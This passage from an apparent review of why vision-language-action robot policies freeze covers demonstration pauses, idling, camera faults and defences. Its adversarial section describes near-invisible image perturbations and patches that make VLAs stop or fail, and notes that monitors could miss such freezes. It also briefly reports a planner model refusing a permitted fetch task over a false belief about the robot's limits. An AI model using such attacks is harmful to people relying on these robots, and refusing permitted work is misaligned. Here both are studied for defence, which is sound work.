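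*When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) reports that when researchers removed the habitual objects from such scenes, the policies' instruction-following score rose from 39.0% to 64.4%. The instruction had some influence all along, but those objects had been drawing the arm away.

Even when language affects the movement, it may only select one trained routine over another. In tests reported in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026), altered instructions often made a policy switch to another task in its training recordings, whether or not that task satisfied the request. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a robot that had to pack a lemon and then a mangosteen. When the mangosteen was missing, the robot packed the lemon and then closed its gripper where the mangosteen should have been.

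A robot that runs through familiar sequences in this way could freeze in an unfamiliar scene because no sequence fits, without having understood the instruction. This can't fully explain the stalls in CoachSI, since the correct step helped and the wrong one did harm. But those controls show that the policies responded to short instructions, not that they had understood the long one.

### What "understands" could mean in a frozen robot

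A single VLA has no separate planner that could hold a goal while the body fails to act. Training on robot data can also damage its language ability. PaliGemma, the vision-language model inside π0, showed considerable understanding of INT-ACT's instructions and objects when Fang and colleagues questioned it before robot training. After training, π0's performance still dropped when they reworded the instructions. SpatialVLA was more fragile, and its intention score fell from 100% to 52.1% when the instruction used less familiar verbs. The original language model's answers are therefore poor evidence of what the finished robot understands.

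"The model still understands" can mean only that information about the goal is present in the network. The stronger claim is that the network has computed how to carry out the instruction, and that the robot would do so if something downstream did not fail.

Researchers can use a read-out, a small classifier trained to identify the goal from the network's internal activity, to test whether that information is present. *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model* (2026) includes runs in which the robot was told not to do something. The robot did it anyway in 95 runs and stalled in 25, and the read-outs detected the forbidden goal in all 120.

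The 25 stalled runs are weaker evidence than they appear that a goal can survive in a motionless robot. The read-outs picked up whichever goal the instruction named, but the instruction is part of the network's input, so its words would be expected to leave a trace. The read-outs also flagged forbidden actions no better than a rule that looks for the word "not". And since the instruction forbade the task, a robot that didn't carry it out wasn't necessarily failing.

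In a further test, the instructions redirected the robot to another goal. A read-out from a late layer predicted whether the robot would comply, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier given only the image and the text did about as well, so looking inside the network added nothing detectable.

Stronger evidence comes from changing the internal activity and observing what the robot does. In *Act with Intent*, Lee, Mo and Han (2026) trained a VLA to represent its immediate objective internally, then edited that representation while the robot worked. When they inserted content from a run with the same objective, the robot succeeded in 84.5% of attempts. Success fell to 45.2% with content from a different objective and to 1.0% with random noise, so the representation clearly affected the movement.

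Lee and colleagues also held the part of the representation that encodes progress at a fixed stage. The robot succeeded in only 7.3% of attempts when that stage was early and 5.5% when it was late. In some attempts it approached the object but never grasped it, and in others it tried to put something down with an empty gripper. These failures came from a wrong internal estimate of how far the task had progressed, but an arm hovering over a carrot without closing its gripper would look to an observer as if it knew its goal and couldn't act on it. Lee and colleagues had trained this model to use such a representation, so other VLAs may not have one as orderly to edit.

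These studies suggest how to show that a frozen robot still understands its instruction. The scene should allow several tasks, so that the image doesn't reveal the goal. A read-out trained on moving robots should identify the goal in frozen ones more accurately than a classifier that receives only the image and the instruction. The evidence would be stronger if the read-out could also identify something the instruction doesn't state, such as which steps the robot has finished. Researchers would then intervene only in the part of the network that produces movements. If the robot resumed the original task, and took up a different one when the goal representation was changed, the goal had probably survived the freeze in a usable form. The FreezeVLA experiments counted inaction and made no such measurements.

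A robot with a separate planner is easier to examine because the planner writes text. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from the company Andon Labs, where language models controlled a small wheeled robot simple enough to need no VLA. During early development, the charging dock malfunctioned while the battery was running low, and the controlling model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, kept receiving the same instruction to redock.

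The model's first replies were sensible. It reported a 19% battery level and a docking timeout, and recommended that someone check the dock's power and the robot's position. Later, with the robot still not charging, the replies ran to pages of mock error messages, a robot therapy session and a musical about docking, with the failed loops numbered into the twenties. Sharrock and colleagues could not reproduce this with newer models, although Claude Sonnet 4 used more capital letters and emojis after each failed attempt.

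The early replies are good evidence that the planner had understood the situation correctly, and the fault lay in the dock. The later pages are evidence only that a language model can keep producing text while its robot gets nowhere. In the same study, another robot stood still because its planner had misunderstood what the robot could do. Llama 4 Maverick declined to fetch butter because the robot had no arms, even though its instructions explained that people would put things on its tray. Even a correct plan doesn't guarantee movement, since an executor can fail to follow the planner's waypoints.

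### Making the movement match the written plan

Some VLAs write a plan before they move, so the plan and the movement of a single network can be compared. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, trained a version of π0 to write all the steps of a task, the steps already finished and the step to do now. On familiar tasks, every written plan was correct, and most failures occurred because the movements didn't follow the plan. In one example, the plan was to pick up the soup, but the arm grasped the cream cheese.

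Wu and colleagues check the movements before the robot makes them. For each step of the plan, the VLA generates ten candidate sequences of movements, and a simulator predicts how each would end. A vision-language model, GPT-4o, checks whether the predicted final image matches the written step. The robot carries out the first sequence that passes.

With this check, the robot succeeded in 94–97% of attempts at familiar tasks. On new combinations of familiar skills, it outperformed earlier methods by up to 15%. When the camera position and background changed, success dropped to 45%, which was still more than 17 points above the next-best method.

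This check could catch some freezes. If the plan is to pick up the soup and a candidate leaves the can on the table, GPT-4o should reject it. Whether the robot then moves depends on the other candidates. If each has an independent chance p of carrying out the step, the chance that at least one of K candidates does so is

1 − (1 − p)^K

If p is 3%, close to the rate at which CoachSI's stalled robots completed a subgoal under the original instruction, the chance that at least one of ten independent candidates works is about 26%. But a stalled robot's candidates are unlikely to be independent, because they come from the same network and the same inputs. If all ten would leave the robot still, the check can only confirm that it is stuck.

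The method also has practical drawbacks. Generating and checking ten candidates took 347 milliseconds, and GPT-4o sometimes misjudged the result, especially when objects were partly hidden. All the experiments took place in simulation, where each candidate can be tested in a copy of the scene. A real robot would need a learned model of its surroundings or a detailed digital replica.

In *From Reasoning to Action*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) avoid repeated checking by training the policy to make its movements match what it has written. Their VLA first writes the intended movement in numbers: the change in the hand's position and rotation, the state of the gripper, and the point in the camera image where the gripper should end up. It then generates the movement from random noise, as π0 does. Some starting noise produces movements that match the written numbers more closely, so a small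 additional network learns to choose that noise.

During this training, the VLA generates eight candidate movements for the same situation. Each receives a reward of the form

R = −(weighted errors in position, rotation and gripper state) + λ · e^(−d/τ)

where d is the distance in pixels between the intended end point and the one in a predicted image of the outcome. The constants λ and τ set how much the end point counts and how quickly the reward falls with distance. The additional network learns to favour starting points whose movements score above the average of the eight. Once trained, the robot generates only one movement at a time and needs no outside judge.

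| Agreement with the written movement | Before alignment | After alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Position error | 0.401 cm | 0.171 cm |
| Rotation error | 0.534° | 0.420° |
| Gripper state matches | 69.8% | 91.8% |
| End-point error in the predicted image | 5.998 pixels | 0.542 pixels |

The gains in task success were smaller. Alignment raised success from 47.5% to 51.8% on one simulated benchmark and from 73.5% to 75.5% on another. On three tasks with a real robot, with 30 trials each, Zhang and colleagues' model succeeded 56.6%, 46.6% and 63.3% of the time, while the best competing model on each task succeeded 40.0%, 33.3% and 56.6% of the time.

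Making the arm follow the written movement more closely can't help when the written movement is wrong. If the VLA writes that the hand should stay where it is, a motionless arm earns a high reward. To test the effect of better reasoning, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol correct the written movements during two difficult tasks. On a flower-inserting task, alignment alone raised success only from 24% to 26%, while correcting the reasoning raised it to 52% without alignment and 66% with it. On a task involving a chemistry tube, success was 22% with neither change, 30% with alignment alone, 40% with corrected reasoning alone and 52% with both. On both tasks, more failures came from the model's decisions than from the arm's failure to follow them.

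## Freezes learned from human demonstrations

Most of the policies described so far learned to move by imitation learning. A person steers the robot through a task many times while software records the camera images, the joint positions and the commands. Training then adjusts the policy until it assigns a high probability to the recorded commands. The simplest version, behavioural cloning, maximises

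Σ log π(a_t | o_t)

where o_t is what the robot sensed at step t and a_t is the command the person gave. A command to stay still counts as much as any other. If the person hesitates for a second at 30 commands a second, the recording gains 30 examples that teach the policy to do nothing in that position.

### Why recordings contain pauses

People pause before difficult movements. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) examined recordings of a person guiding a simulated arm to a drawer and pulling it open. On reaching the handle, the person stops for several time steps, perhaps to make sure of the grip, before changing direction.

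The equipment also causes pauses. *MoMaGen* (2025) attributes hesitation before a grasp to the difficulty of judging depth in a simulated scene. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team, 2026) describes operators whose video lags behind the robot, so they notice an overshoot late, wait for the picture to catch up and then correct it. Operators also stop to switch one controller between the arms, the waist and the wheels. When the team let people control all three at once, the median time to pick something off the floor and put it on a table fell from 35.7 to 16.7 seconds.

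Policies learn this timing along with the movements. Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, trained policies on recordings from experienced and inexperienced operators placing a square nut on a rod. In runs that needed only one grasp, the inexperienced operators took 1.74 times as long as the experienced ones to get from grasp to success. The policies trained on their recordings took 1.95 times as long as those trained on the experienced operators' recordings.

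### How a one-second pause becomes permanent

A person demonstrating how to open a drawer knows how long they have been waiting, but many policies receive only the current images and joint positions, which hardly change during a pause. If the person waits for 30 steps and pulls on the 31st, the policy gets 31 training examples with nearly the same input, and the arm stays still in 30 of them.

If the policy picks commands at random in proportion to these examples, it pulls with probability 1/31 at each step. It waits 30 steps on average, as the person did, but in about 5% of cases it is still waiting after 90 steps, or three seconds, since (30/31)^90 ≈ 0.05. If it always takes the most probable command, it never pulls. A policy trained to minimise the absolute error doesn't pull either, because it learns the median of the examples, which is to stay still.

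Action chunks should help, since a chunk longer than the pause also contains the pull. But robots often discard the end of a chunk, and Yu (2026), in *VREgo*, found a policy that got stuck for this reason. A simulated arm had to put a block on a tray, let go of it and then stack a cube on top. In the human recordings, the fingers opened a median of 28 frames, about a second, after the block had touched down. The policy predicted 50 steps at a time and the robot executed 8 of them, which led to the following loop:

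1. The gripper holds the block on the tray. The policy predicts 50 steps, and the gripper opens at step 48.
2. The robot executes steps 1 to 8, in which the hand stays still and the gripper stays closed.
3. The policy receives the same input as before and predicts the same 50 steps, so the opening is again 48 steps away.

If each chunk had continued from where the robot stopped in the previous one, the gripper's opening would have been 40 steps away in the second chunk and 32 in the third, and the robot would have let go during the sixth. In the episode that Yu examined, 144 of 155 chunks contained the opening, always at step 48, and the robot never reached it. In general, a robot that executes only the first E steps of each chunk gets stuck before a movement at step r if E < r and its inputs stay the same while it waits.

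Yu's policy started every chunk from the same random noise, so identical inputs produced identical chunks. With fresh noise for each chunk, the command to open the gripper might sometimes have come early enough for the robot to execute it. Yu examined only one episode in this detail, but in 49 of 100 test layouts the robot put the block on the tray and never reopened its gripper.

A robot can also repeat itself while moving slightly. *ExRL* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated arm that computed a new chunk after every action and kept repeating the beginning of a movement. Over the stretch examined, the hand moved 19.4 millimetres, but the commands changed only 3.6% as much as they would have within the original chunk.

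One remedy is to give the policy a memory, so that it can track how long the robot has waited. However, Lazzati and colleagues report that policies with a full history of observations usually perform very poorly, because the recordings cover few of the enormous number of possible histories. π0.7 can receive six past frames, which is a compromise between no memory and a full history.

### Google DeepMind's study of idling

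Chen, Brakel and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation*, studied how often robots stop in this way and whether a small push can free them. The work, from Google DeepMind, defines idling as

‖q(t+1) − q(t)‖ < ε for more than T steps in a row

where q is the list of joint positions and ‖·‖ is the overall size of the change. The thresholds ε and T depend on the robot. The rule needs no knowledge of the task, but it also can't distinguish a freeze from a useful wait.

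The main tests used nine simulated tasks for a pair of robot arms, such as putting a glass on a rack, with 214 to 616 human demonstrations per task. The researchers counted how many failed episodes contained idling.

| Policy and setting | Failures that contained idling |
|---|---|
| Main policy, simulated arms | 84.9% |
| Main policy without small movements in its training data, and with longer execution | 3.5% |
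| Diffusion policy, simulated arms | 22.3% |
| Real robot hand inserting a connector | 90% |

The main policy was trained to minimise absolute error, which pulls its predictions towards the median action, so the effect in the drawer example may explain part of its idling. A diffusion policy, which starts from random noise, can represent both "wait" and "move", which fits its lower idling figure. However, idling in a failed episode may not have caused the failure, because the robot may have stopped after knocking the object out of reach.

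Chen and colleagues examined whether the idling policy was switching rapidly between actions that cancel out or repeatedly choosing the same useless one. They drew repeated samples of the main policy's actions and found an average variance of 0.00038 in idle states, about a sixth of the 0.0023 in other states. The policy was therefore repeating the same action, and drawing another sample would rarely have helped.

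Their remedy changes the robot's position instead. When the rule detects idling, the robot receives the command

a = σ · q_now + (1 − σ) · q_start

where q_now is its current joint position and q_start its position at the beginning of the episode. With σ = 0.6, the value used in the main tests, the command points 40% of the way back to the start. A joint that began at 0° and is now at 50° would get a target of 30°. The policy then continues from a slightly different position and may predict a different movement.

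In simulation, this push raised the main policy's success rate by 4.4 percentage points on average, and by almost 10 points when the task was to put fruit in a bowl. It worked better than adding random noise to the actions. The policy had idled in 84.9% of its failures, so given the small average gain, most of those failures must have needed more than a push. With the diffusion policy, successes rose from 28 to 34 out of 60 on one task and from 35 to 38 on another, but these differences could be due to chance.

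The gains were larger on a real robot, a three-fingered hand that had to pick up a connector and insert it into a socket. The push lifted the arm by 5 centimetres over half a second. The rate of full insertion rose by 15 to 35 percentage points, depending on the connector. Each method had only 20 trials, so a 15-point rise means three more successes.

This policy had learned from a million simulated runs by an expert policy. Those runs contained no pauses, so it can't have copied its idling from them. Chen and colleagues suggest that it idled because the real world differed too much from the simulation, or because it couldn't distinguish neighbouring states that required different movements. A robot can therefore enter the same loop without having seen a pause in training, as long as it predicts no useful movement and the scene stays the same.

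The researchers also used idling to improve the main policy. They trained it to make the actions from successful episodes more likely and the actions that led to idling in failed episodes less likely. This raised the success rate by 3 points on average compared with training on successful episodes alone.

### Arms that never start

A robot trained on demonstrations that begin with a pause can fail to start moving. *OpenVLA* reports that every demonstration in one dataset began with a command of all zeros. A model trained on this data often predicted zeros and froze. Removing the first step of each demonstration prevented most of the freezes.

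*From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, the October 2026 study of a low-cost arm, provides the most detailed evidence. The arm had 30 seconds to put a green ball in a basket and ignore two red ones. The study trained four policies on between 12 and 200 demonstrations by one operator, who typically sat still for 2.8 seconds before moving.

| Policy | Movements predicted / executed per chunk | Episodes in which the arm never started |
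|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy, original recordings | 48 / 24 | 106 of 110 |
| Diffusion Policy, trimmed recordings | 48 / 24 | 15 of 150 |
| SmolVLA, original recordings | 50 / 50 | 94 of 200 |
| ACT, original recordings | 100 / 100 | 0 of 300 |
| π0.5, original recordings, two training methods | 50 / 50 | 0 of 310 |

The trimmed recordings were the same demonstrations without the idle lead-in. Trained on them, Diffusion Policy delivered the ball in 49 of 150 episodes, up from 3 of 110. It still failed to start in 15 episodes, nine of them after training on only 12 demonstrations. To check that the robot itself hadn't changed between the tests, the researchers retrained one model on the original recordings and ran it alongside the models trained on the trimmed ones. The retrained model failed to start in 9 of 10 episodes.

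Other factors besides the lead-in affected whether the robot started. The room was darker during the tests than during the recordings, and in brighter light, Diffusion Policy trained on the original recordings started in 16 of 50 episodes instead of 2. Two other models trained on the original recordings, with a setting that averages the network's weights during training, started in 12 of 20 episodes. SmolVLA wasn't trained on the trimmed recordings, so the study doesn't show whether trimming would have helped it too.

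ACT, a small policy trained from scratch without a language model, and the VLA π0.5 never froze on the data that made Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA freeze. One possible reason is how far ahead each policy predicts. The demonstrations begin with a motionless lead-in of 84 steps, at 30 steps a second. Diffusion Policy predicts 48 steps at a time, so for roughly the first 37 steps, the correct prediction is to stay still throughout. ACT predicts 100 steps, which always include the first movement. But prediction length can't be the whole explanation, because π0.5 and SmolVLA both predict 50 steps.

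Chunk length can't fully explain SmolVLA's behaviour either. About 42% of its examples from the lead-in contain no movement. If SmolVLA produced motionless chunks at the same rate, more than 90% of episodes would include some movement within three chunks, or five seconds. But 47% hadn't started after 30 seconds. SmolVLA must have produced motionless chunks more often than they occurred in the recordings, much as Chen and colleagues' policy kept repeating one action.

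π0.5 might have escaped because it saw each recording less often during training. But with 12 demonstrations it saw each frame about 31 times and always started, while SmolVLA with 200 demonstrations saw each frame about 12 times and failed to start in 19 of 40 episodes. π0.5 is also larger and had more varied robot training beforehand, which could have protected it, though the study didn't test this.

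In the study, four SmolVLA models trained on the same 200 demonstrations, differing only in random seed, failed to start in 8, 7, 4 and 0 of 10 episodes. The pause comes from the recordings, but whether a policy turns it into a freeze depends on the architecture, the training and partly on chance. A developer who tests only one trained model may therefore miss the problem.

### What the remedies cost

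Developers who remove pauses from their data have to decide which ones are useless. *SCAP* (2026) removes pauses wherever they occur, however short. *Practice Makes Policies* (2026), in which robots collect their own demonstrations, removes the frames recorded while a vision-language model was computing what the robot should do. *CrafterDojo* (2025), which trains an agent for a survival game, keeps long waits because some are deliberate, such as standing beside a stone that blocks a skeleton's arrows.

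| Source | What the filter removes |
|---|---|
| *OpenVLA* | The first step of every demonstration |
| *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* | The idle lead-in |
| *MoMaGen* | Any five-step interval in which no joint moves by 0.001 or more |
| *Practice Makes Policies* | Any frame after which no joint moves by 0.001 or more |
| *SCAP* | Any step in which no joint moves by 0.0001 radians or more and the gripper hardly moves |
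| *CrafterDojo* | Waits shorter than 20 steps, and all commands given during sleep |

Removing the lead-in is the safest of these, because nothing useful happens before the operator moves. A filter applied to the whole recording can delete slow, careful work. At 15 frames a second, a limit of 0.001 radians per frame is 0.015 radians per second. A half-metre arm turning one joint just below this speed moves its tip about 7 millimetres a second, and it could be pushing a plug into a socket.

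Chen and colleagues ran into this problem. They removed small movements from the training data and had the robot execute 40 steps of each chunk instead of 20. Idling almost disappeared from the failures (3.5% in their results), but the overall success rate often fell, even after extensive tuning. They suspect the small movements occurred mainly where the task required precision.

Some pauses also give the hardware time to catch up. Yu rewrote the VREgo recordings, partly by dropping frames in which the hand had barely moved. The retrained policy held on to the block until the end in only 5.5 of 100 layouts on average, compared with 49 before. But in about 49 layouts, the gripper now opened and never closed again, so many runs still failed before the grasp. The gripper also lagged about a centimetre behind its commanded position on the way down. Yu therefore put a pause back in by hand, adding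 a rule that made the arm wait at the grasping point and close the gripper only once it had arrived there.

If a filter removes every pause, the policy also has no examples of when to stay still. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* raises this concern and reports that six VLAs, each tested in 200 episodes with an empty instruction, started moving every time. The study didn't compare filtered with unfiltered data, so the filtering may not be the cause. When the researchers added examples of holding still to one model's training, it avoided touching objects in almost all episodes with an empty instruction, but in two of three training runs the arm often drifted by 5 centimetres or more.

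Executing more of each chunk leaves the data intact but makes the robot slower to respond. ACT executed 100 steps at a time on the low-cost arm, so the arm moved for 3.3 seconds without using new camera images. This did little harm when the task involved balls lying still on a table, and ACT delivered 37 of 40 after training on 100 demonstrations. But if a person reached into the workspace just after a chunk began, the arm would keep moving for seconds.

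A robot can avoid part of this drawback by executing long stretches only when needed. In VREgo, whenever a chunk of actions included a release, Yu had the robot execute the chunk through that release. None of the robots then held the block until the end, and the share that completed both placements rose from 18% to 24.8%.

Luo and colleagues trained a small extra network to choose how many steps of each chunk the robot executes. It tended to choose fewer steps near an object and more in free space. In one simulated task, when they kept the same step counts but assigned them to the wrong situations, the success rate fell by 38 to 58 percentage points. On a real arm, the network often chose very few steps early in training, and the robot spent so much time waiting for new chunks that they began to penalize the network for it.

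## Freezes and faults that enter through the camera

A policy that has learned to pause can freeze even when the camera image is good. A bad image can also stop a policy that would otherwise have moved, or keep an arm moving when it should have stopped.

### Altered images that make a model stop

Wang and colleagues altered camera images from LIBERO's simulated tasks, changing each colour value by at most 4 on a scale of 0 to 255. They then gave each image to a VLA with an instruction that they had not used to make the alteration. They counted the attack as a success if the model consistently output its "do nothing" or end-of-output token.

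| Model | Random noise, average | Altered images, range over four task sets | Altered images, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 8.3% | 92.2–98.4% | 95.4% |
| SpatialVLA | 0.0% | 63.7–82.8% | 73.3% |
| π0 | 0.0% | 41.1–70.0% | 59.8% |

The average across the three models was 76.2%. The images worked with instructions they weren't made for, so rephrasing the request would probably not have got a robot moving again.

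The paper treats random noise as ineffective, but on one of the task sets it stopped OpenVLA 16.2% of the time. That rate would be a serious fault in a robot with a poor camera. The comparison has no figures for unaltered images, so OpenVLA might also output "do nothing" in some of these scenes without noise.

In tests on SpatialVLA, alterations of at most 1 step in 255 had almost no effect, while those of up to 8 or 16 steps succeeded around 95% of the time. Ordinary video compression also shifts colour values by a few steps, so it might weaken an alteration of 4 steps, but the experiments didn't test this.

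The simulated tests assumed an attacker with full access to the model's parameters, which is easier to get because all three models are public. One alteration may also work on many tasks. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (Wang, Xu and Li, 2026) reports on patches, which are small altered areas within an image. Patches developed on one set of tasks cut OpenVLA's success on three other sets from 53–73% to 10% or less. A patch can be a printed sticker in front of the camera, but the freezing alterations are spread thinly over the whole image, so an attacker would most likely have to change the video signal itself.

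### What the stop token can and can't show

The freezing experiments presumably used the later version of π0, which outputs tokens, not the original, which uses flow matching. The paper says the model ends its output with a token and cites the work behind the later version, but it also lists π0 as a model with continuous outputs.

The 59.8% figure may not apply to robots that use flow matching, since they have no stop token to trigger. Four of Wang, Xu and Li's attacks likewise couldn't be applied directly to π0, which uses flow matching, because they relied on OpenVLA's action tokens. But flow matching doesn't protect against every attack. Another of the three researchers' patches cut π0's success rate on one set of tasks from 95% to 12%, by making it fail in general rather than stand still.

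Wang and colleagues also state that a frozen robot can look like it is on standby or has finished its task, so safety monitors can miss the freeze. This is plausible for models that output the same token when frozen as when a task is complete. But they did not test any monitors, and even a simple check of whether the joints have moved since the instruction arrived might catch such a freeze.

Although the tests counted only inaction, the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) repeats the strongest interpretation, that the altered image "severs the perception-action link". The results fit another explanation equally well. If the altered image caused the network to misread the task as finished, the end token would be the correct output for that reading, and the link between perception and action would still be working.

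Research on patches makes misperception a serious possibility. Wang, Xu and Li examined the visual features inside attacked VLAs and found that some patches produced the features of a second robot arm where there was none. Another patch suppressed the features of the real arm. They didn't examine images made to cause a freeze, which may work differently.

### When the image freezes and the arm keeps moving

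Cameras also fail without an attacker. A hand can cover the lens, or a broken connection can leave the robot with the last image it received. In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) compared these two faults in π0.5 and GR00T, a VLA from Nvidia. Each model had a scene camera, which showed the table, and a wrist camera, which moved with the hand. They either blacked out one camera's images or kept repeating the image from the moment the fault began. The other camera and the instruction stayed normal.

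With normal images, π0.5 succeeded in 93.1% of 450 simulated episodes. Success fell to 28.9% when the scene camera went black and to 5.8% when its image froze. The same faults in the wrist camera reduced success to 13.1% and 3.6%. GR00T succeeded more often than π0.5 with a black scene image (51.6%) but never succeeded with a frozen wrist image.

The faults differed much more in what the arm did to its surroundings. The table shows results for π0.5 on one of the task sets, with 150 episodes per condition and the fault present from the start.

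| Camera input | Task success | Episodes that displaced another object | Episodes with sustained high force | Episodes with a joint above its speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95.3% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Scene camera black | 23.3% | 14.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Scene camera frozen | 2.7% | 39.3% | 36.7% | 85.3% |
| Wrist camera black | 21.3% | 5.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wrist camera frozen | 0.0% | 42.7% | 36.0% | 38.0% |

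Sustained high force means more than 100 newtons, about the weight of ten litres of water, for at least five steps in a row (roughly a quarter of a second). The measure includes the arm pressing against itself, so not all of this force acted on objects. With a frozen wrist image, the arm touched things it should not have touched in 19.5% of steps, compared with 1.4% with a black image and 2.0% with a normal one.

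A simplified model shows why an outdated image can be so harmful. Suppose the policy moves the hand a fixed fraction k of the distance it sees between hand and target:

x(n+1) = x(n) + k · (x_target − x_seen)

With a working camera, x_seen is the hand's current position, so the steps shrink as the hand approaches the target. If the hand starts 20 centimetres away and k is 0.1, it is about 2.4 centimetres from the target after 20 steps. With a frozen image, x_seen stays at the starting position and every step is 2 centimetres, so the hand reaches the target after ten steps and is 20 centimetres past it after 20.

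The recorded commands are consistent with this pattern. Suh and colleagues compared the directions of these commands with those of commands given under normal images, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. With a frozen wrist image, the median similarity was at least 0.99 during the first 20 steps (one second). In steps 50 to 79, it was between −0.10 and 0.07.

By the same reasoning, when the camera image freezes, the robot keeps repeating the policy's first response to that image, whether that is staying still or reaching. A black image has a milder effect, perhaps because it contains no outdated position to act on. Both models also moved in smaller steps during blackouts than with normal images, which would limit what they hit.

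On a real WidowX arm that had to put a block in a bowl, π0.5 succeeded in all ten trials with normal images. It succeeded in nine of ten when the scene camera's image was black and in five of ten when it was frozen. With so few trials, the difference between those two results could be due to chance. When the wrist camera's image was black or frozen, it failed every time. In two of the nine successes with a black scene camera image, the arm touched something other than the block, so success doesn't guarantee a harmless run. In simulation, the arm tended to approach its joint limits when an image froze, but the real arm didn't do so consistently.

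### Where proprioception helps

In the results so far, the models also received proprioception. Suh and colleagues trained a second version of each model without it. In the 150-episode comparison, removing proprioception lowered π0.5's success rate from 23.3% to 12.7% with a black scene camera, and from 21.3% to zero with a black wrist camera. With frozen images, success was already close to zero, so it could not fall much further.

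Proprioception also helped the robot hold on to objects. When the wrist camera went black after the gripper had closed, π0.5 dropped the object in 4.0% of episodes with proprioception and 28.7% without it. For GR00T, the figures were 6.7% and 42.7%. But when the wrist image froze at the start, π0.5 touched other objects more often with proprioception (19.5% of steps) than without it (12.6%).

To find out what the policies were missing, the researchers hid parts of the scene from one camera while leaving the physical simulation unchanged. When the scene camera couldn't see the arm's links and the gripper's palm, π0.5 succeeded in 63.3% of episodes with proprioception and 18.7% without. Proprioception made no difference when the wrist camera couldn't see the objects, because joint measurements give the position of the arm but not of the objects. Success was 2.7% either way, even though the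 scene camera still showed the objects.

Proprioception helps less when the image is frozen, because the joint readings indicate that the hand has moved while the image still shows it in its old position. The policy has not learned in training which to rely on.

### Repairs that restore success but not safety

Suh and colleagues tried two remedies. The first trained the policy with black images from the affected camera in 20% of the examples. The second, which needed no retraining, used software to detect when an image was completely black or exactly repeated the previous one. The software then replaced the network's internal representation of that image with an average computed from normal images. The table shows π0.5's success before and after each remedy, with proprioception and with faults present from the start. The values before each remedy differ slightly because they come from separate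 tests.

| Fault | Training with black images | Replacement with an average |
|---|---|---|
| Scene camera black | 22.0% → 94.0% | 22.7% → 64.7% |
| Scene camera frozen | 2.7% → 53.0% | 6.0% → 68.0% |
| Wrist camera black | 20.7% → 73.3% | 23.3% → 24.0% |
| Wrist camera frozen | 0.0% → 30.0% | 0.0% → 26.0% |

The training figures apply only if the developer knows which camera will fail. When training covered both cameras, the success rate was only 12.7% with a frozen image from the scene camera and 8.7% with one from the wrist camera.

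Both remedies could also make the robot more dangerous. When the scene camera was black, replacement nearly tripled success but doubled the share of episodes in which the arm displaced another object, from 6.7% to 13.3%. Suh and colleagues suggest that a blackout reduces movement, while the average representation may lead the policy to act as if it had a valid view. In models without proprioception, training with black wrist images reduced excessive joint speeds when the wrist image froze. But it raised unintended contact from 5.9% to 10.0% of steps, and the robot still never completed the task.

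The effect of replacing inputs also depends on when the camera fails. When the wrist camera went black during a grasp, the unmodified policy succeeded in 115 of 150 episodes, while the policy with replacement succeeded in only 76. A policy that is about to finish may do better without replacement.

Another option is to give up on the task and stop. *ActFovea* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks whether the movement visible in the camera images matches the movement of the joints. In 2,000 simulated episodes in which both cameras sent π0 only repeated images, the system stopped the arm every time, two steps after detecting the fault. Without the stopping mechanism, the arm carried out about 259 more steps. The system completed none of the tasks, while π0 alone completed 3%.

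A cruder rule held the arm whenever images were old or repeated. When images arrived three frames late, π0 alone succeeded in 76.2% of episodes, but adding the rule reduced this to zero because it never released the arm. ActFovea corrected for the delay and raised success to 86.0%. Yu and colleagues point out that an unchanging image may also result from a legitimate pause. Their system limits how far the arm moves after a fault, but doesn't guarantee that the arm will avoid a collision or stop where it can safely remain.

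ActFovea would probably miss a freeze caused by an altered image. If the model outputs no movement, the joints stay still and the camera picture doesn't change, so the two match. Yu and colleagues cite the freezing attack but don't test their system against it.

### Defences against altered images

The defence by Wang, Xu and Li also relies on proprioception. It uses the joint angles and the robot's known shape to compute where the arm should appear in the image. It then uses the network's visual features to find where the network locates the arm. If the two positions are too far apart, the defence hides the suspicious parts of the image from the network until the positions agree.

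In simulation, the defence raised OpenVLA's success under attack from 0–10% to 40–75%, while success with normal images changed by no more than 3 percentage points. When a real arm had to put a toy duck in a bowl, an altered patch reduced its successes from 19 to 5 out of 20 trials, and the defence brought them back to 16. The method needs a calibrated camera, and it can miss an attack that changes how the network processes the objects but not how it processes the robot.

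Lu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *CertVLA*, aim for a mathematical guarantee. Their defence covers different parts of the image with masks, chosen so that wherever a patch up to a given size appears, at least one mask hides it completely. It accepts the movement computed under one mask only if adding each of the other masks in turn hardly changes it. Because at least one of the masks hides the patch, an accepted movement must be close to one that the patch couldn't have influenced.

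Masking takes extra computing time. With K masks, each decision requires between K + 2 and K² + K + 1 runs of the model. If nine masks were enough, that would be 11 to 91 runs, which could take 2 to 15 seconds at OpenVLA's speed of about six runs a second if they followed one another. The guarantee covers only alterations that fit inside a square of fixed size, not those spread over the whole image.

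None of these studies tested its defence on images made to cause a freeze. The check on the arm's apparent position might detect such images if they disturb how the network represents the robot. Hiding parts of the image would be less useful, because the alteration covers the whole image.

### After the altered image is gone

Even a perfect detector acts only after the altered image has influenced the robot. In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the harm remains. Their patch covered about 5% of the image and misdirected a simulated arm controlled by OpenVLA-OFT. Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) had introduced this type of patch, along with an early defence, in *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*.

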